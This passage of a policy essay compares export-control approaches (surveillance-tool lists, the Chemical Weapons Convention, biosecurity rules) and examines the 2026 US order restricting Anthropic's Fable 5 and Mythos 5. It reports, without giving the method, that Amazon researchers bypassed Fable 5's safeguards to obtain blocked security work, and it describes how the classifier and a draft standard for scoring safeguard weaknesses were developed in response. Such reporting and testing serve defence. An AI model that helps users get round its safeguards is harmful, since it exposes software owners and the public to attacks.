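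Defenders of the controls can reply that licensing was never a ban. It gives governments information, because exporters must disclose their customers, and EU authorities can look up each other's refusals and consult about nearly identical deals. It also makes unlicensed sales a crime and gives governments leverage, since a seller that wants future licenses has a reason to drop a customer they object to.

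The last of these points has the most support, because of the FinFisher case. The Italian government did have leverage, but used it only after a scandal. The value of the information is hard to judge because governments keep most of it private.

The entries may have reduced spyware sales even though the trade survived. Suppose that sales would have tripled without controls, and that the controls prevented a quarter of them. Sales would still have grown to 2.25 times their original level, and an observer who saw only the growth would conclude that the controls had failed. Measuring the effect requires comparing actual sales with the sales that would have taken place without the entries, which no one can observe directly. Similarly, the end of Hacking Team and FinFisher does not show that the trade shrank, because their customers may have bought from someone else.

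The entries probably made it harder for European companies to sell openly to the worst customers, at least where officials were willing to refuse. There is no good evidence that the entries reduced the trade as a whole.

### The missing records

Better data could narrow this uncertainty a good deal. The most useful record would list every application with its product, destination, type of customer, value and outcome, and whether the goods were shipped. Researchers could then check whether refused customers later used another company's spyware, which groups such as Citizen Lab can sometimes detect on victims' phones. They would also need sales figures from before 2015, which may survive only in company files.

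The 2021 regulation seemed likely to provide much of this. Human Rights Watch (2021) expected it to show how many applications each member state received for each technology, and for which destinations. But the Commission's 2024 guidelines separate the figures for technologies from those for destinations. Human Rights Watch criticizes this choice, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. The latest report shows that there were 18 applications for intrusion software in 2024, and that surveillance applications as a whole named 71 destinations, but it doesn't show where the intrusion software was going.

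Quartz (2026) reported that when Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their records, only about half replied, and France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused to release theirs. Amesys was based in France, FinFisher in Germany and Hacking Team in Italy, and the Predator scandal broke in Greece. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation in September 2026. It would already have some licensing data to work with, because member states send it through a shared electronic system.

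## What can regulators use when no list separates harmful tools from useful ones?

Even an accurate list entry produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose that companies make 100,000 transfers of some kind of software in a year, and that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose also that a list entry covers 95 percent of the harmful transfers and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Officials would receive 95 license applications for harmful transfers and 4,995 for harmless ones, so only about 2 percent of applications would be for harmful transfers.

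A narrower list entry improves that share but misses more of the harm. The figures in the table, like those above, are invented, but the pattern holds generally.

| Entry | Harmful transfers caught (of 100) | Harmless transfers caught (of 99,900) | Harmful share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of harmful, 5% of harmless | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Catches 70% of harmful, 1% of harmless | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
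| Catches 40% of harmful, 0.1% of harmless | 40 | 100 | 29% |

The narrowest entry reduces applications from 5,090 to 140, but 60 harmful transfers go ahead without review instead of 5. If an entry caught 95 harmful transfers and these were to make up at least half of the applications, it could catch no more than 95 harmless ones, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. No wording for penetration-testing tools came close to this.

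The broad entry could still serve as a first filter if an inexpensive second check followed, because harm is about 19 times as common among the transfers it catches as among transfers in general. License Exception ACE adds a check on users and purposes for intrusion tools, and AI companies do something similar when they offer a capability only to vetted customers. A legislature can also write a test of purpose into the law itself and use the list for something else.

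### The general-purpose criterion

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention regulated toxic chemicals even though no list could sort them into harmful and useful ones. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. A ban on every toxic chemical would have closed much of the chemical industry, while a ban on only the known weapons would have let states develop new ones.

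The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses a general-purpose criterion. It treats all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The same substance can therefore be lawful in one setting and not in another. Police may use tear gas against a riot, but the convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University publishes the convention's text.

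The condition on types and quantities matters because anyone can claim a peaceful purpose. A laboratory that tests antidotes might need a few milligrams of nerve agent. If inspectors found a barrel of it there, the quantity would violate the condition, and they would not have to prove what the director was planning.

The convention also has lists, called schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these lists support inspection. They don't define what the convention prohibits. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that could be used as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses, with the most widely traded ones in Schedule 3. A state that makes a Schedule 1 chemical has to describe the facility to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which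 runs the convention, declare its plans each year, and accept inspections. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt from these duties.

### Novichok, before and after the list

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury. In June a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same kind of poison, and she later died. British authorities identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

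No Novichok was on the schedules at the time. Western governments knew of the Soviet program by the 1990s, but according to Costanzi and Koblentz they kept these agents out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicizing a new class of weapon. An entry that describes something dangerous precisely enough to control it also shows others what to make, a problem the encryption and computer controls hardly had.

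The weapon was unlawful despite the gap, because under the general-purpose criterion a poison used to kill is a chemical weapon whether or not it is on a schedule. If the schedules had defined the prohibition, Britain would have had to argue that the convention covered a substance its members had never listed.

Adding the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months from the Salisbury attack. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the drafting problem. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of molecules, which covered about 300 billion theoretical structures even without counting some permitted variations. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven. Critics said that the broad version might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and also that two families were not enough.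 The entries on intrusion software were similarly open to objections that they covered both too much and too little.

Members adopted the broad families in November 2019, along with some other chemicals Russia had proposed. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020 (OPCW 2019). About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that combined features of several new entries but matched none of them. Kelle concludes that no list of chemical weapons will ever be complete.

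The Navalny case also shows that the general-purpose criterion can do little alone. The poison's legal status was clear, but establishing who had used it was harder. Russia first proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. Members could have asked for a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool, but did not. Kelle doubts that one would have produced more than circumstantial evidence.

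Listing had practical benefits. Members now have to declare work with the listed agents, and the OPCW has added data on some of them to the database its laboratories use to identify samples. Kelle adds that officials without training in chemistry can't easily tell what an unfamiliar molecule is, let alone what its owner intends. But the new duties didn't cover facilities that a state had already dismantled, and Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the center where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated.

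### The EU rule on unlisted surveillance technology

The EU has tried a more limited open rule for surveillance exports. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use export law, can require a license for an unlisted product. The rule covers only "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed to covertly monitor people through data from information or telecommunication systems. It applies only if the customer may intend to use the product for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

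Article 5 can apply in two ways. A national authority can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a license, much as the US Commerce Department singled out two Anthropic models in June 2026. Otherwise, an exporter that learns through its own checks that an item is intended for a use the article covers must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. Member states may also require a license when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion. They publish such measures in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

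The duty to report depends on what the exporter knows. SIPRI notes that the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines interpret "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse. This gives a company a reason not to look closely, because a thorough check may create a duty to report and cost it the sale. According to Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, the guidelines suggest warning signs, such as marketing material that stresses covert uses. But Human Rights Watch points out that exporters don't have to look for these signs. Germany's licensing agency has tried to close this gap with a leaflet warning that deliberately ignoring obvious signs can amount to awareness.

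The definition of a cyber-surveillance item is as problematic as the knowledge test. Under the guidelines, a product qualifies only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance, and surveillance is covert if people can't objectively expect it. It is unclear whether this includes facial recognition software that analyzes street camera footage, since everyone can see the cameras. Companies asked for worked examples when the Commission published a draft, but SIPRI found none in the final version.

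A Swedish case shows how this definition can exclude intrusive tools. The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that get past a phone's lock and encryption and copy its messages, photos and location history. Human Rights Watch reports, from trade data, that the company has exported such tools to India, where authorities have been implicated in hacking activists and journalists. The group found no specific evidence that anyone in India had misused MSAB's products. When it asked the Swedish licensing authority about the tools, the authority pointed to the guidelines, which exclude products not specially designed for covert surveillance. That reading is defensible because police who copy data from a seized phone are usually not acting covertly, but the copying exposes a journalist's data as much as covert surveillance would.

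The EU added a purpose test in Article 5, but it applies only to products that first meet a description of what they were designed to do. The chemical weapons ban has no design test, so chlorine counts as a weapon when it is used as one, although nobody designed it for that. A general-purpose program such as an interpreter stays outside Article 5 even if the exporter knows that a secret police force will use it against dissidents.

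There is little sign that Article 5 has been important in practice. SIPRI wrote in October 2024 that its use had been limited, probably because exporters did not know how to apply it. The European Commission's latest figures combine listed and unlisted products, but they allow a rough upper bound on applications for unlisted ones. Of the 320 applications to export surveillance items in 2024, 297 were for interception systems, communication monitoring software or intrusion software, all of which are types of product on the EU list. If those three categories contain only listed products, at most 23 applications, or 7 percent, were for unlisted ones. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 23 must have been for other listed products.

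The rule may have an effect even when there are few applications, since a company may drop a sale once it sees warning signs. Article 5 can also cover a new product sooner than the list can. Switzerland has proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement control services that trick phone networks into revealing a user's location, but SIPRI expects political divisions to prevent this for some time. An EU authority could require a license for such a service now. The Commission began a general evaluation of the regulation in June 2026, and its public consultation ran until October 15, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

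### Lists of pathogens and lists of results

Biology allows a more direct comparison, because the United States has regulated dangerous research both by the organism and by the expected result. Its select agent rules list several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins. A laboratory must register to keep one, and the government checks the people who will have access. Agencies review the list at least every two years. The list works reasonably well for controlling storage, because there is a clear answer to whether a freezer contains anthrax bacteria.

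A list is less useful for controlling experiments, which can make a harmless organism dangerous. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had altered the mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. The altered virus killed even many of the mice vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox does not infect people, so there would be no reason to put it on a list of human pathogens. But the result raised the worry that someone could alter a human virus in the same way.

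In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended reviewing experiments by their likely effects. It named seven kinds of concern, including making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen spread more easily. A 2012 federal policy adopted a similar list of effects but covered only research that also involved one of 15 named agents and toxins. No coronavirus was among them, so the policy did not cover an experiment to make one more transmissible. In 2017 a separate framework for research funded by the health department filled part of this gap. It covered projects likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of which pathogen was involved.

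A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, a deadline the office missed. The order also told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. It defines that research by its results rather than by a list of organisms. Research on any infectious agent or toxin is covered if it could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven results, such as wider host range, resistance to treatment or the return of an extinct pathogen. Under the order, the US therefore still uses the select agent list to control who may possess an organism, but uses expected results to decide which research the government will fund.

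A rule based on an experiment's results requires someone to predict them. The mousepox team said its result was a surprise, but two other scientists in Australia later argued that the team could have foreseen it from earlier work. If experts disagree about this when they know the outcome, a university committee will find it harder to decide beforehand. The phrase "seeks or achieves" makes the order cover unexpected results, but only once the altered organism exists. A list of organisms is cruder, but a laboratory can apply it before the experiment without predicting the results.

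### What open criteria cost

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the standard economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case afterward. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone has to follow or enforce them. Rules are therefore usually better for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

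Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 to apply to each case, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 1,000 cases. This favors lists for trade in goods like valves, where exporters face the same question thousands of times.

Kaplow also warned against comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters want, so the errors of a crude list don't discredit rules in general. This criticism fairly applies to much of what people say about control lists, including the 2013 entries. But more detail helps only if the relevant facts are available when someone applies the rule, and the exporter of an interpreter doesn't have them.

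Open criteria leave people uncertain about what the law covers, sometimes even after they have acted. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon. Prosecutors applied it to Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, giving her a minor burn on the thumb. The law literally covered this, since Bond had used toxic chemicals for a purpose that was not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to turn ordinary local assaults into chemical weapons crimes. The result was sensible, but it came seven years after the arrest, and a reader of the statute could not have predicted it with confidence.

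Officials have to interpret an open criterion, which gives them discretion that a list would not. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to that kind of discretion in the Bernstein case. Poland's approval of telecommunications interception systems for Rwanda is a recent example of it. The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights abuse and found none. Human Rights Watch reports that Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Another government could have applied the same EU criteria and refused approval.

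This makes enforcement uneven, as do differences in how closely governments check. German exporters have been warned that they can't avoid the law through willful ignorance, while a company elsewhere in the EU may have only the guidelines. Helder and colleagues add that Britain and the United States have no equivalent of Article 5, so a company that dislikes the rule can sell from there.

The most serious difficulty in important cases is proving intent. A buyer that plans repression won't say so in the contract, and a state that has poisoned someone controls most of the evidence. Regulators can make proof easier by using facts that stand in for intent, as the chemical weapons ban does with quantities. Quantity is a good clue because a weapons program needs more of a chemical than a research project does. An equivalent for software is harder to find, since one copy is enough for any purpose.

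Some of these costs fall with time. Kaplow observed that a decision under a standard can serve as a precedent, which gives later cases something closer to a rule. But EU governments keep most of their decisions on surveillance exports secret, so an exporter in 2026 can learn little from Article 5's five years in force. Publishing anonymized summaries of a few dozen decisions would give companies the worked examples they asked for.

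### When a closed list is still the better choice

A closed list works well for things with few harmless uses. If 1 in 10 transfers of a specialized product were harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000, an entry with the same error rates as the broad one at the start of this section would catch 9,500 harmful and 4,500 harmless transfers out of 100,000. About 68 percent of the applications would then be for harmful transfers. An entry with these error rates can therefore work well for nerve agents or spyware suites, even though it is nearly useless for ordinary software.

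Lists are also better when the person applying the law can't investigate. A customs officer can compare a label or measurement with a list entry, but can't find out what a foreign buyer intends. When a mistake can mean prison, people deserve to know in advance what is forbidden. That is a strong reason to prefer a list, or at least to require proof that the accused knew of the harmful purpose.

With the Novichok entries, as with the Wassenaar revisions of 2025, rivals agreed on a technical description. Russia and its accusers could settle which molecules inspectors should look for without agreeing on who had poisoned Skripal.

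A government can combine a list with an open criterion, and the chemical weapons ban is the best evidence that this works. A chemical missing from the ban's schedules escapes routine inspection but is still banned as a weapon. Under most export controls, by contrast, a product that matches no entry can be exported unless a catch-all control applies, so each gap in the list matters much more.

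## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

The US export control list does not cover most AI models, because no entry now describes general-purpose models and the broader entries for software and technology rarely fit them. The government has tried to control them anyway. In January 2025 it added an entry for model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a license for two named models, without relying on any entry.

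### Why a general model matches no entry

Export law can treat an AI model as software or as technology. Software is usually controlled only if it is "specially designed" for a listed item, and technology only if it is "required" for one. A general-purpose chatbot that can discuss machine tools was not specially designed for them. It is also hard to call the chatbot "peculiarly responsible" for any one product's performance, which is the test for "required" technology.

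For less general models, SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Raw data reveals little about the developer's purpose. Data selected and labeled for a task reveals more, and the finished model may clearly enable an item on the control list. Many arms manufacturers collect and label their own data, which makes their models easier to classify.

This approach should work for a model that only finds tanks in aerial photographs. It works badly when a general model outperforms the specialized ones, because the list can then cover only the weaker models. Suppose a company trains a small model only to write exploits and sells it as a testing tool to vetted customers. Entry 4D004 probably covers that model as software specially designed to generate intrusion software. A much larger general model may write better exploits, but the entry probably doesn't cover it because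 its maker designed it for general use.

SIPRI warns that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. It recommends control-list entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. It also recommends that governments state more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

### Can a model's answers be controlled technology?

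An AI model that needs no export license can still produce an answer that needs one. In BIS's 400-megahertz example, only techniques D and E are "required" technology. If a general-purpose model in the United States explains D and E to an engineer abroad, its answer contains controlled technology. If someone has already published D and E, the same answer needs no license.

This gives the developer an almost impossible task. A manufacturer knows what is in its blueprints and where it is sending them, but a chatbot's developer would have to recognize the technique in each answer, check whether anyone had published it and find out who was asking, all before the answer appeared. A model might also generate a technique that nobody has published. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that export rules suit "discrete transfers of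 static information between known parties" and not systems that answer anonymous users on demand.

The results are especially odd in cybersecurity. The Wassenaar members left intrusion software itself off the list, so a model that writes a working exploit may export nothing controlled, even though an attacker would often prefer finished code to an explanation. Explaining an unpublished method for developing the exploit may count as exporting listed technology, unless the explanation goes to someone who will fix the flaw.

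### The entry for model weights

Entry 4E091 avoided these problems by controlling model weights but not the answers models produce. BIS created it in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

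Developers can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation for language models is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the limit, while training it on 15 trillion takes about 9 × 10^25, which is under. The entry was therefore nearly as easy to apply as one for valves. It used compute as a proxy for ability because more training compute generally produces a more capable model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed limit would have missed a growing number of capable models.

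Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two exclusions. The entry did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A license exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights, except to countries under an arms embargo.

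There were good reasons for both exclusions. Open weights count as published, and nobody can recall them, just as the government could not recall PGP. Requiring a license for a closed model weaker than a freely available one would reduce its developer's sales without keeping the capability from anyone.

The exclusion for weaker closed models also addressed the problem of limits going out of date. Officials had to keep raising the old computer limits by hand, but this limit would have risen automatically whenever someone released a stronger open model. However, a Chinese company could therefore have loosened the US control by releasing a good enough open model. Exporters would also have had to determine which of two models was more powerful, which is difficult by any measure except training compute.

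These controls were never tested in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later the GAO concluded, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that this non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because the department had not finished repealing it. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for 22 months, until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

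In June 2026, the United States still had an export control entry for model weights that it was not enforcing. Enforcing it would not have addressed officials' concerns that month, because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards sent certain requests, including many about cybersecurity and biology, to a less capable model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defensive security work, through a program called Project Glasswing.

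Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 that it now needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

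Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. He did cite a general risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained security work that the safeguards should have blocked.

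The government eased the restriction in stages:

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 to 30 | Nobody | Approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | The general public, with a stricter filter | Approved US organizations, with talks about adding partners |

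Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. It had a small number of known users, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick's letter of June 26 allowed access for "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The letter also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Like License Exception ACE, this arrangement depended on who the users were.

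On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

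On the same day, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. The company called these commitments and did not describe them as terms of the June 30 letter. One of them clearly mattered to Lutnick, who had noted on June 26 that Anthropic would help develop standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. But another developer could not learn from the public record what it would have to do to get a similar order lifted.

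### Did export law allow the order?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

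Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter, which works as a catch-all control aimed at one company. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are private, but public rules often follow.

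In the Anthropic letter, the department went much further and for the first time treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not identify any item that this technology would help someone develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

Treating use over the internet as an export was a bigger change. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code passes to the user. Under that view, a model's answer could be an export if it contained controlled technology, but access to the model would not be. Companies have relied on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote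 access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes a shift from regulating transfers to regulating mere use.

The military intelligence provision names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Once Lutnick lifted the order, the government could argue that the dispute was moot, as it had done successfully in the Bernstein case.

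### The case for acting quickly

Officials had reason to worry. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards on Fable 5 had failed broadly, anyone with an account might have been able to use those capabilities. A proposed rule with a 60-day comment period would have come too late. The order also worked immediately, because Anthropic ran the models on its own service and could switch them off.

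Critics accept part of this argument. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

Later evidence makes the danger look smaller. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could find the flaws the Amazon researchers described. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily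 strong.

On June 12 the government could not be sure whether a small weakness was part of a larger one, so a pause of a few days while experts checked would have been easy to defend. The pause lasted eighteen days, which is harder to justify for a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially since the order also covered people in allied countries.

The controls also raised suspicions of bias. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the use of selective controls, without published criteria, against a "disfavored firm". This history doesn't prove retaliation. Two weeks after imposing the controls, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release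 of its GPT-5.6 model, which suggests a wider concern. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government could check whether it had treated the two companies alike.

### Was this a failure of a list?

The order had the faults of a bad list entry. It was over-inclusive because it covered Canadian office workers and Anthropic's own engineers. If Anthropic's tests are right, it was also under-inclusive because it didn't cover other models with the same demonstrated ability. But Lutnick had named two products rather than misdescribed a technology, so this was mainly a failure of a discretionary order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over the most advanced models and no coherent standard for using it.

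If BIS had published an entry, Anthropic could have known before the release whether it needed a license, and afterwards what change would remove the requirement. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put such an entry in 0Y521, a holding category on the US list, once it has identified the technical parameters that matter.

The hard part is identifying which models to control. Anthropic's evidence suggests that an entry for models that can find flaws and demonstrate exploits would cover much of the industry. An entry based on training compute would cover large models that aren't especially good at hacking. The lack of a workable entry helps explain why the department resorted to a letter, but not why the letter had no end date or why the department published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it when it acted.

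Another possibility is to publish a standard for judging weaknesses in safeguards, without listing any models. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a weakness on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The June weakness would have scored low on the first measure if other models really could do the same work. One objection is that companies would be writing the test for their own products, but a government could adopt the measures and set the passing scores itself.

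### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government confidential access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

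The Center for American Progress argues that a licensing system emerged anyway. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government, then released it on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, so its cooperation was not entirely voluntary. Still, these events are weak evidence of how the administration's framework works, because they happened before it was finished.

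The administration reportedly completed it in early August and kept it private. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that in mid-October the public still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

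Secrecy removes the main advantage of both lists and open standards. A developer outside the process can't check a new model against the framework, as it could against a list, or learn from earlier decisions, as people do under an open standard.

### Would a license for AI models violate the First Amendment?

The Bernstein case left open whether the government may require a license to publish code, and AI models make that question harder. The Ninth Circuit panel considered source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. Nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, so the argument that they are speech is weaker. A model's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whether they would count as the developer's speech or whether the user's right to receive information is the stronger claim.

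If courts treated a license requirement as a prior restraint, the government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly, justify each refusal, and allow judicial review. The June order would probably have failed, since it had no published standard and applied "until further notice".

The government could reply that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of any ideas in the tool's output. That argument is fairly strong for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied for security work. It is weaker for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but which people also used to draft essays and discuss politics.

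A court might never reach the constitutional question. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The unpassed bill on remote access would help a company challenge a future order on those grounds.

### Open weights and China's draft list

An is-informed letter can restrict only items that are subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers, screens some users and blocks dangerous requests can therefore face an order like the one in June, while one that has already published its weights can't. Sellers of penetration-testing frameworks complained about the same unequal treatment under the 2013 entries. Officials could try to step in before a developer publishes its weights, but that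 would be the clearest case of prior restraint.

The exemption is still sensible. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. For AI, this means controls on closed models are useful only while the best open models are clearly weaker.

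China has proposed similar limits. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The US order treated that kind of access as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

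China's commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. But until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is too early to tell whether officials can apply the draft list's descriptions consistently.

### AI chips

Chips are much easier to list than models because they are physical objects with a measurable speed. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the fastest ones to China. But the limits have changed with trade policy, as the computer limits did. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The chips had to be on sale in the United States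 already. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the change implemented Trump's plan to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

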